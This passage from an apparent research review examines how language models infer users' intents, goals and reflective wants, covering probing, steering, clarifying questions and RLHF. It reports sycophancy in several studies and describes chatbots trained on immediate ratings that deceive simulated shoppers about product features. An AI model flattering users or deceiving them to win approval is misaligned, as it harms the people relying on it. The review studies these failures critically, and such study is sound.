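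Some of the fall reflects how easy the first test was. The researchers kept 30 of the 100 tasks for testing, but the declarations in front of them came from the same small set as in training, so a probe could score well by recognising particular sentences. The two kinds of text also differ in ways unrelated to how a user reveals an attribute, since one is a single short message and the other may be a long exchange or an elaborate attempt to trick the model. The standard for a correct answer also changes, from what the user declared to what the model would say about the user. A misplaced dividing line between answers is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because a measure that ignores the line and depends only on whether the probe ranks users in the right order also fell, from 1.00 to 0.66, where chance is 0.50.

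The same problem could affect any probe for intentions trained on messages in which people state their intentions. Such a probe may only learn to recognize how people announce a want. Its accuracy on more announcements is then very weak evidence that it can tell what people want when they don't say so, which is the case that matters for an assistant. Kwon's held-out openings and implied intents guard against part of this, but nobody yet knows how well those probes would work on conversations like those in Holmov and colleagues' data.

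The risk is greater for a study of reflective wants, because the easiest way to produce examples is to make up users who mention their future regrets. A probe trained on messages like "I know I'll hate myself for this tomorrow" might be useless for Ruth, who has no such thought at midnight.

### Asking a model what the user is seeking

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to tell people what they would like to hear. They mainly examine *social sycophancy*, in which an assistant excessively affirms what users have done when they ask something like "Am I in the wrong?" They hypothesize that models do this because they wrongly assume the person is looking for reassurance.

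The messages come from six sources. Three contain personal dilemmas, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people who were in the wrong ask whether they behaved badly. The other three contain trivia questions, questions from cancer patients and their relatives that rest on a false belief, and, for comparison, a sample of general chatbot use.

The simplest way to find out what a model assumes is to ask it. Cheng and colleagues told each model to "infer your top three possible mental models of User A", with a probability for each, before it replied. When a user wrote about feeling left out of a friend's wedding, Llama-3.3-70B gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 that they were confused and wanted an explanation, and 0.2 that they were angry and wanted empathy.

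Across the personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them depending on the source. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For general chatbot use, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing, so the assumption that users want validation depends on the kind of message.

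To get numbers for training probes, the researchers also asked models to score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. They expected six of these to go with more sycophancy, such as seeking validation, seeking emotional support and being right. They expected less sycophancy with the other three, which were seeking information and guidance, practical help, and objectivity. The average score for seeking validation was 0.73 on the Reddit posts, compared with 0.21 for general use.

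But the average score for seeking information and guidance on the same posts was slightly higher, at 0.76, and the gap was wider on another set of requests for personal advice, at 0.83 for information and 0.62 for validation. The dimensions are independent, so a user can score high on several. These models therefore detected that people with dilemmas want advice. They may misjudge how much the same people also want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and which of the two should shape the reply.

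Cheng and colleagues compared the three best models' scores with human ratings of 90 messages and found only moderate agreement. When people rated one message high on a dimension and another low, the models also scored the first higher about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better on emotional support, at about 90%, and worse on objectivity, at 60% to 69%.

The researchers also applied the nine scores to eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in what Cheng and colleagues call delusional spirals with a chatbot. GPT-4o and Gemini gave users higher scores for seeking support, company and belonging as the transcripts went on. Llama-70B's scores did not rise, perhaps because it handles long texts poorly.

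### From assumptions to replies

A model's answer to a question about the user may not match anything that affects its ordinary replies. To look for a connection, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the nine scores from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B as they processed the user's message. On new messages, the larger model's probes separated high scores from low ones with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the same ranking measure. Probes trained on only one source of messages worked almost as well on the others, so they had not just learned to recognise the Reddit forum.

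It is uncertain what the probes found, for two reasons. Kwon's probes used only the last position, but each of these used the average of the hidden states over the whole message, so it could pick up emotional words wherever they occurred. The probes on Llama-70B also predicted Gemini's scores nearly as well as Llama's own, at 0.81 compared with 0.85. Since Llama's hidden states cannot contain Gemini's assumptions, the probes must at least partly be relying on features of the message from which any capable model would draw a similar conclusion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may capture correlated features of language. A word-count baseline would help show how much the probes depend on such features.

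Steering gives better evidence that the directions matter. The researchers steered the models by shifting their hidden states along each direction at a range of strengths, and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 5 on three aspects of social sycophancy. *Validation* is how much a reply affirms the user's feelings and point of view, *indirectness* is how much it hedges instead of answering clearly, and *framing* is how fully it accepts the question's premises.

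Steering towards the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy made replies more validating and more indirect overall. Steering towards a wish for information or practical help made them less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the user's premises. These opposite effects are a useful control, because a general disturbance of the model would not be expected to produce them. However, the study does not compare the steering directions with random ones, and most of the results are correlations, which measure how consistently a score rises with steering strength, not how much it rises.

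The directions for validation-seeking itself had a narrower effect. At least six of the seven reliably made replies more validating, but none made the models accept the user's framing more. If that holds more widely, assuming that Ruth wants validation would make an assistant warmer towards her without making it less likely to ask whether resigning is the right idea.

Steering models towards *objectivity-seeking*, the assumption that the user wants an objective view, made their replies more indirect with nearly every probe. This was the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had predicted, since they expected the models to become less sycophantic. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct. On that reading, models respond to a wish for objectivity by laying out considerations on all sides, though a person who asks for an objective view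 may want a frank verdict. The steering also had small effects on accuracy, making the models more likely to agree with wrong answers to trivia questions and less likely to correct false beliefs about cancer. Even-handedness hardly explains why a model would agree that Ganesha has the head of a lion, so the direction may encode something other than its label. Objectivity-seeking was among the hardest of the nine for the probes to predict.

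After steering, the researchers asked the models again what they assumed about the user, which Kwon's study did not do. The reported score moved the right way for 17 of 27 probes on Llama-70B, but for only 15 of 36 on Llama-8B. So for many of the directions, there is no good evidence that they encode the intended assumption, even where steering with them changes the replies.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes directly on how sycophantic the replies were. Steering with these probes controlled sycophancy about as well as steering with the assumption probes, but it reduced the quality of the replies more. Scores from a separate model that rates reply quality fell by more than 50% in the worst case, whereas the largest drop with the assumption probes was around 10% at the strengths the researchers used.

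### What people expect from an AI

We can only call an assumption mistaken if we know what people want. To find out, Cheng and colleagues asked crowdworkers about the same questions in two ways. One group imagined putting the question to an AI system and answered, "What kind of support would you primarily expect?" The other group saw no mention of AI and answered, "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?" Both groups could choose informational support, such as objective advice, or one of two kinds of comfort, reassurance and empathy.

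The researchers used 50 of the Reddit posts and 48 pairs of short questions. In each pair, one question seeks reassurance and the other seeks a critique. For example, in one version a user worried about having been annoying asks whether an email sounds okay, and in the other the user asks for a critique of the email's clarity and tone. The table gives the share of answers that favored information over comfort.

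| Question | No mention of AI | Put to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing for reassurance | 6% | 42% |
| Asking for analysis | 80% | 77% |
| Reddit posts | 32% | 46% |

The difference is large for the questions that invite reassurance, smaller but still statistically significant for the Reddit posts, and absent when the wording already asks for analysis. The models' own scores are closer to those in the first column. On the reassurance questions, the models gave validation-seeking an average score of 0.83, even though the prompt told them they were AI assistants.

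Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned from conversations between people and fail to adjust for people seeking something different from a machine. This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because one group reported what they would *expect* to get, while the other reported what somebody was *seeking*. A person may expect information from an AI because they doubt that it can comfort anyone, yet still want comfort. A further experiment avoids this problem by asking annotators what the writer of a text was seeking, and describing the text either as a message or as a user's message to an AI. Annotators again saw more desire for information and practical help when they thought the message was addressed to an AI.

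The study shows a difference in degree, not that people don't want comfort from an AI. Even in the AI condition, 58% of answers chose comfort on the questions in which users fish for reassurance, as did 54% on the Reddit posts. By this measure, a model that assumed all these users wanted comfort would be right slightly more often than not, but wrong more than 40% of the time. Cheng and colleagues point out that the expectations people report may not be their real preferences, and the answers about the Reddit posts came from strangers rather than the people who wrote the posts.

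The origin of the models' assumption is also uncertain. The assumption could come from text written by people for people, or from post-training on replies that users rated highly. The study doesn't compare models before and after post-training.

### When the encoded want is the wrong one

Suppose Ruth finishes her letter and asks, "It isn't too harsh, is it?" Her wording is typical of someone who wants reassurance, and the models in Cheng and colleagues' study would probably score her high on validation-seeking. But Ruth may have turned to an assistant because her friends always take her side and she wants an honest answer. In that case, a model that infers she wants reassurance has misjudged her, although it was right to look beyond her literal question.

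This failure needs a different remedy from the one in Kwon's study, where steering the model towards the intent it had encoded helped because that intent was right. If the model has Ruth's intent wrong, the same steering will produce an answer that is more soothing but serves her worse. Cheng and colleagues found that just getting a model to state its assumptions before it answered could make its replies more sycophantic. A developer therefore needs to know whether what a model encodes about a user is correct before increasing its influence on the model's answers.

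A probe trained on a model's labels can be accurate even when the model misjudges the user. The probes in both recent studies learned to predict a model's labels for the user. If the model wrongly labels Ruth as seeking reassurance, a perfect probe will predict the same label.

The two studies on intent also found errors in opposite directions. Kwon's models tended to criticise people who wanted applause, whereas the models in Cheng and colleagues' study responded as if people wanted reassurance when they may have wanted a verdict. The studies used different models, but they also covered different subjects, with finished projects in the first and quarrels and relationships in the second. One possible explanation is that models rely heavily on what people who send a certain kind of message usually want. Holmov and colleagues' results fit this. The 128 numbers for each user were close to the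 average for all users, and they estimated that only about a fifth of the representation was specific to the individual. If this is right, a model may treat Ruth and Colin much alike even after each has told it something that sets them apart. Neither study on intent can show whether this happens, because neither includes real people who sent the same message and wanted different things.

A systematic mistake would still be useful evidence that models represent wants, since a real representation can be wrong and cause the model to make errors. Cheng and colleagues come closer than Kwon to showing this for wants. The models report an assumption that conflicts with what many people say they would expect. Their hidden states contain a related direction, and steering along it changes the reply as one would expect from the assumption. The evidence linking the direction to the assumption is weaker,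 because steering often failed to change what the models reported.

These studies, like Kwon's, don't test what people would want on reflection, because seeking validation, information or the truth is a form of communicative intent. Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows users a model's assumptions about them, updates during the conversation and lets them overrule the model. Ruth could use it to correct the assistant about what she is looking for that night, but she couldn't correct it about things she hasn't yet thought through.

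## Inferring unstated goals and asking about them

People often ask for a thing without saying what it is for, so their final goal may leave no trace in the wording of a message, whereas their communicative intent usually leaves some. Researchers have studied final goals mainly through models' behaviour, by withholding part of what a person wants and checking whether the model can name it, act on it or ask about it. A model that reliably names hidden goals must have computed something about them by the time it answers, but its behaviour alone doesn't show when.

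### Goals implied by a plan

A bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use this example to introduce a common misunderstanding, in which people leave out some of their goals because they are wrong about what a machine knows or can do. Suppose a person has a set of goals $G^*$ but gives the machine only the set $G$. There is a risk of misalignment if some sequence of actions ends in a state $s$ that satisfies

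$$G \subseteq s \quad \text{but} \quad G^* \not\subseteq s.$$

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could recover the missing goals by generating 500 puzzles from five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and directing rovers. Each puzzle had two to six goals, and they hid one to five of these from an imaginary robot. They also gave an imaginary human false beliefs about the starting state. A planning program found the shortest plan that would achieve all the human's goals if those beliefs were true. The language model received this plan, both versions of the starting state, the rules and the robot's goals, and had to name all the human's goals.

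The main clue to a person's unstated goals is their plan. In one example, the robot knows only that block 5 should go on block 1, but the human also wants block 3 on block 4. A plan that moves block 3 suggests a hidden goal, since the shortest plan contains no wasted actions. Yet the human might be moving block 3 only to get it out of the way. A model could find every hidden goal by listing everything the plan would bring about, so it also matters how many goals it names that the human does not have.

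Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, finding 75% of the hidden goals in the Rovers domain. It named exactly the right hidden goals in 56% of those puzzles, and only 5% of its answers included goals the human didn't have. In Blocksworld, it found 44% of the hidden goals, and 25% of its answers included extra goals. Mistral-Small-24B added extra goals to 82% of its Blocksworld answers, with an average of four each. Qwen finished only 66 of the 100 Rovers puzzles, mostly because of limits on time and text length, so its score there may partly reflect which puzzles it finished.

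In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions before answering. Another language model, which knew the hidden goals, played the human. The table shows the share of these goals that two of the models found with and without asking questions.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after questions |
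|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Gemma improved in every domain, but Qwen got slightly worse in four of the five. Qwen also became much more likely to invent goals, and 34% of its Rovers answers included surplus ones. The simulated human may be partly responsible. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false answers, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete.

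No model asked a question unless told to, but this is weak evidence that models tend not to ask, because the prompts in the first experiment called for an immediate answer. The evidence that models infer goals is stronger, because Sikes and Sreedharan chose the goals at random. Knowing what people usually want would have been little help, so the models had to infer the goals from the plan.

The human in the study has false beliefs, but the study doesn't test what the human would want on reflection. The goals stay the same whatever the human might say after learning the truth. In the rent example, a customer who discovered that the credit card charged a large fee might prefer to pay from the current account, but a model that named the customer's original goal would still be right by the study's standard.

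### A known preference in a new situation

Some assistants store users' preferences between conversations. A stored preference may still be true but irrelevant to the current task. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether eight models could tell when to use a stored preference.

Each of their 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations. The preference should guide the answer in the first situation but not in the second, because of circumstances such as who the recommendation is for or how much money is available. The models first had to choose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two departed from it (with or without saying so), and one was off topic. A model succeeded on a pair only if it followed the preference in the first situation and chose a departure in the second. Choosing at random would succeed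 12.5% of the time. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 23.6% of pairs and Claude Opus 5, the best, on 66.4%.

The models did far worse when they wrote the replies themselves. They produced two suitable replies for only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and used the preference in both situations for 71% to 92%. These figures exclude pairs in which a reply covered both possibilities without choosing, which might sometimes be sensible. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across the two tests because the scoring differs. But each model, when writing its own replies, used the preference in both situations at least 71.8% of the time even on pairs where it had chosen correctly from the four replies.

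In one pair, a user at a market asks what to order, and their stored preference is to drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. When their wristband can pay only for coffee from a self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 correctly picks the reply recommending the urn coffee from the options it is given. But when it writes its own reply to the same user, it advises skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

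It is less clear whether Claude's own advice was bad, since someone that particular about coffee might well prefer to wait. Lu and colleagues didn't ask anyone who had the preference. In a revised sample of 200 pairs, two annotators agreed on 99.25% of judgements about when a preference should apply. This suggests that the labels reflect common sense, but a particular coffee drinker may not want what others would expect from someone with that preference.

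A stricter prompt, which told the models to distinguish between whether a preference is true and whether it applies, raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. But Astra still used the preference in both situations for 54% of pairs. Storing more of what a person has said about themselves therefore won't necessarily help an assistant serve their goal, because the assistant also has to judge what those statements imply in new circumstances.

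### Requests with something missing

*Agents* are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, and they can do a lot of work based on a mistaken guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for an exact count of the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary of the file in one version, and just the file's name in another. The study tested five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its context and run its tools. With three attempts at each version, there were 20,160 runs.

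The agents could ask questions, but nobody answered. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have achieved. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question, and let $F$ be the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimate for each run is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F.$$

A run without a question keeps its own result, while a run with a question is given the average result for the complete request. A run succeeds if it completes the task without breaking a constraint.

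| Version of the request | Task completed | No constraint broken | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
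| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked useful questions most often when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they completed the task as often as before but broke the unstated rules nearly every time. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies they asked a question in only about 4% of those runs, assuming they would otherwise have succeeded about as often as usual. The score of 0% makes the agents look worse than they were, because the evaluators enforced rules that nobody had told them about. But it does show that an agent may do very little to find out what a person would object to.

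*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a model can notice them. A request that omits a fact may look complete, and the user can rarely tell what the model lacks. The same is true of Ruth's letter, since nothing in her message indicates that a reference is at stake.

How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software surrounding the model. With the same models, and averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. A low rate of questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to represent a gap in the request.

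In *AM-Bench*, the researchers chose which information was missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out in practice, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a *deep research agent*, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. In 176 of the 203 cases in which someone rewrote a query after seeing an answer, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The added information was most often the scope of the question (45%), followed by technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%), with some overlap.

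Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks and scored three agents' reports against the original queries. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered the scores significantly, while removing preferences had less effect. The reports' citations remained just as accurate, so a reader could easily mistake a well-supported answer to the wrong question for a good one. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their search terms also drew less on the user's query and more on sources other than the query or the documents they had found, which suggests that they filled the gap from general knowledge.

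Wen and colleagues treat the information added in the 176 rewritten queries as something each person had wanted from the start but failed to express. Some of it probably was, but each person had also just read a report on the subject and may have formed a new wish as a result. In that case, the last query could be closer to what the person wanted on reflection than to what they originally meant. The logs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

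Evidence from ordinary chat also suggests that assistants ask too little. *Human-AI Grounding* (Shaikh) reports that users asked models to clarify their replies three times as often as models asked users to clarify their instructions. The ratio was only 1.5 when a person played the assistant. The logs come from Bing Chat and an early public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so they cover older models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. Newer models can also ask unnecessary questions. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, GPT-5.2 did so in 38% of the trials in which it asked any questions, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

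### Recognising a gap and acting on it

A model may fail to ask a clarifying question because it hasn't detected that anything is missing, or because it has detected the gap but answers anyway. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes Su and Cardie's finding that models often labeled a question ambiguous when asked about it directly, but by default just answered it. This supports the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since the direct question may itself prompt the model to look for an ambiguity it would not otherwise have detected.

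Probing can help here because it needs no such prompt. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no knowable answer, such as questions about the future. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question separated the two kinds with 97.4% *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on each kind. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals did not usefully distinguish the two kinds. On average, the hidden states for the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further along the "unanswerable" direction than those for the ones it declined.

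The result shows that a model can fail to hold back even when its hidden states contain a strong signal that it should, but there are explanations other than the model knowing it couldn't answer and answering anyway. The answerable questions came from quiz datasets, while other researchers had written the unanswerable ones specifically to have no answer, so the two sets may differ in style, and the experiment had no word-count baseline to check for this. Some refusals of answerable questions may also have been appropriate, because a small model doesn't know every quiz answer. And since the experiment didn't steer the model, there is no evidence that this direction affects whether it answers.

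SimpleToM, a benchmark that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, found a similar gap in behaviour alone. In one story, a shopper picks up a tin of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the till. Models usually answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould. But GPT-4o correctly predicted what characters would do next only 49.5% of the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3%. When Gu and colleagues reminded it of its own answer about what the character knew and had it reason from there, both figures rose above 90%. The later *PairPref* results suggest that much more capable models still have a related difficulty, since they often pick out the right reply but don't write it.

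An assistant that immediately writes Ruth's angry letter may likewise have information about what she will think of it in the morning. Getting it to use that information may not be simple, as Kwon found when the vague prompt backfired.

### Training models to ask

Researchers have tried to improve matters by training models to ask better questions. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, simulated a household assistant that makes breakfast for 16 characters with hidden preferences, such as olive oil instead of butter in an omelette. Their method uses two copies of a model, a "teacher" that can see the preferences and a "student" that can't. Suppose the teacher adds almonds to the cereal and the student wouldn't have. The student then proposes a question that might have led it to do the same, such as which toppings the person likes. Patel and colleagues score the question $q$ by how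 much it raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action $a^t$, given the history $x$:

$$\Delta_q = P(a^t \mid q, x) - P(a^t \mid x).$$

If the increase is large enough, the student learns to ask the question at that point. Otherwise, it usually learns to copy the teacher's action. With new characters, the trained model satisfied preferences at a rate 6.1% higher than the best untrained alternative.

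*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. Its trained model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model both for asking at the right time and for asking a question that recovers the missing fact. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary test questions into dialogues in which the model gets the missing information only if it asks for it.

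All these methods train the model to recover something already settled. The clearest case is *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025), which starts with a profile of someone's taste in films that a language model has compiled from the person's ratings. The method removes items from the profile one at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and trains a model to ask the question that would restore the next item. A simulated user answers from the complete profile, or says "I don't know" if the profile has nothing relevant.

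A questioner trained in this way learns to find out efficiently what the profile says. If the profile says that someone likes action films, the best possible questioner will discover that, but whether the person would rather watch fewer of them has no effect on the training. Similarly, if Ruth's profile were compiled at midnight, perfect questions would recover her anger, her wish to resign and her opinion of the manager, but they would never lead the simulated Ruth to reconsider resigning.

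### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time and can be annoying, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth it. In 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed that software should decide whether to interrupt someone by comparing the expected value of interrupting with that of staying quiet. Shaikh takes up this idea for current assistants. The comparison works differently for reflective wants than for stated goals, as a hypothetical example shows.

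Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.7 that Ruth's goal is to leave the firm, and 0.3 that it is to stay and have her manager treat her better. A resignation letter would suit the first goal and a formal complaint the second. A fitting reply is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0 and asking which she wants costs 0.1. If the assistant writes the resignation letter at once, the expected value is 0.7. If it asks, it always writes the document that fits her answer, which gives

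$$1 - 0.1 = 0.9.$$

The assistant should therefore ask. If the likelier goal has probability $p$, and asking a question is $c$ times as bad as acting on the wrong goal, then asking is worthwhile when $1 - p > c$. Here $c = 0.1$, so the assistant should stop asking once it is more than 90% sure.

This calculation treats Ruth's answer as the standard. Now suppose that what she would say matches what she would want on reflection only 80% of the time, whichever goal she states, and that when they differ she would want the other option. If the assistant writes the resignation letter at once, it is right when she would say "leave" and stand by it, or when she would say "stay" and think better of it:

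$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

If it asks and follows her answer, it is right 80% of the time, and the value after the cost of the question is

$$0.8 - 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Asking is still the better choice, but its advantage has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08. If $r$ is the rate at which her answer matches her reflective want, the advantage is

$$(1-p)(2r-1) - c.$$

With the numbers above, this is zero when $r$ is two thirds. Below that, asking is worse than not asking, even though the assistant learns exactly what Ruth would say. Better questions of the same kind can't raise the value above $r$, because the person who made the request answers them in the same mood and with the same information.

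Asking good clarifying questions is therefore evidence that a model represents uncertainty about a person's goals, but only weak evidence that it represents what the person would want on reflection. It counts as some evidence because what people say they want usually matches what they would want on reflection, and because good questions are often about an action's consequences, which also matter on reflection. But a model could get a perfect score on any of these clarification benchmarks without computing anything about how a person's answer would change if they thought again.

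### Questions that prompt reflection

Some questions change the conditions under which the person answers. Ruth can answer "Do you want the letter to be formal or informal?" without reconsidering anything. But if the assistant asks, "Your next employer may ask him for a reference. Would you still send this?", she has to answer with a relevant fact in mind. The assistant could also remind her of something she said earlier, such as that she has no savings, and ask how she would manage until she found work. Or it could write the letter and ask whether she would like to read it again in the morning, which would give her time to calm down rather than more information.

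Such questions are more intrusive, so suppose that asking one carries a penalty of 0.2 instead of the 0.1 in the example above. If it makes Ruth's answer match what she would want on reflection 95% of the time instead of 80%, its expected value is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary question. Colin has already thought about the reference and would stand by his answer, so the same question would only irritate him. The choice of question therefore depends on how likely the person's answer is to change.

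The question can steer the person's answer. An assistant that mentions only the risks of resigning will tend to get a different answer from one that also mentions the drawbacks of staying. Kanwal and Tran's point that asking about a preference can alter it is especially relevant here. Asking Ruth again later, in neutral terms, would help to show whether she had thought the matter through or just gone along with the assistant. The reflective dialogue that Blair and colleagues tested can also steer people's answers.

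A benchmark for this skill would need people, or at least simulated people, whose answers can change. It could give a model Ruth's conversation and Colin's, allow one question in each, and score the question by how well the answer predicts what the person wants the next day. To do well, the model would have to raise the reference with Ruth but not with Colin. It could do so reliably only if it had some information about which facts each of them had already considered and which would change their mind.

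## Approval in the moment and endorsement on reflection

An assistant can ask Ruth a question that makes her think again, but it is more likely to learn to do so if its training rewards it. Much of the reward in training comes from how people rate replies when they receive them. If Ruth gives the angry letter full marks at midnight, that rating stays in the training data even if she changes her mind by breakfast. Training on such ratings encourages a model to encode what people approve of in the moment, but doesn't separately encourage it to encode what they would want on reflection.

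### How ratings become a target

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *preference model* to these choices. It gives each reply a score $r$, and the scores predict how often people will choose reply A over reply B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

If the angry letter scores 2 and a short civil one scores 1, the preference model predicts that people would choose the angry letter about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

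What Ruth would want in the morning affects this training only as far as it affects the rating. Sometimes it does, because a thoughtful rater would mark down a letter that was sure to lose her a reference. A paid rater who reads her message in the afternoon is also calmer than she is, but knows less about the job. But a rating can reflect a reply's consequences only as well as the rater foresees them, and the reply itself can mislead the rater about them.

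### Pleasing customers and serving them

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this problem in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K television, but only the chatbot can see the details of the three products on offer. The researchers score each visit by its *true utility*, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. If they buy a product that has it, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

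Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves with a utility of 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a utility of 1 and gets −1. In simplified form, the expected value of the visit depends on whose account of the world $s$ one uses:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U].$$

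Here $b$ stands for the customer's beliefs after the conversation and $P$ for a simulation's account of the products. The chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by changing what the customer believes, but describing a product favourably cannot make it look better in $P$ as long as that account doesn't depend on the conversation.

Liang and colleagues simulated each purchase and its result, and collected feedback only after the rater had seen the result. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. When the researchers instead trained a chatbot on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell below zero.

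They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
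|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who saw only those could not tell that one chatbot served its customers much worse. This is good evidence that training on approval can produce an assistant whose help people do not endorse in hindsight.

It is weaker evidence about reflective wants, because the researchers gave each participant a requirement, and hindsight showed only whether the purchase met it. Participants couldn't decide that they didn't need 8K after all. For Ruth, the equivalent would be finding out whether the letter had said everything she wanted to say, but whether she still wants to say it matters more. Simulated hindsight is still closer to a reflective want than ordinary hindsight in one respect, because it can average over many possible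 outcomes and so depends less on luck.

A separate test checked the simulation against a different group of 30 people. They visited two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority always preferred the same shop as the language model. But the researchers do not mention showing these people any outcomes, so the test supports the simulated first impressions more than the simulated hindsight.

The results also don't show that the better chatbot encodes how customers will feel later. It may have learned only to be more accurate, since describing the products accurately would earn it most of the reward without any information about the customer. Results on a set of hallucination tests fit this explanation. A model trained on simulated hindsight averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for one trained on immediate feedback.

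### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what the person did next.

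Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

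To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. An earlier filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the rates are approximate.

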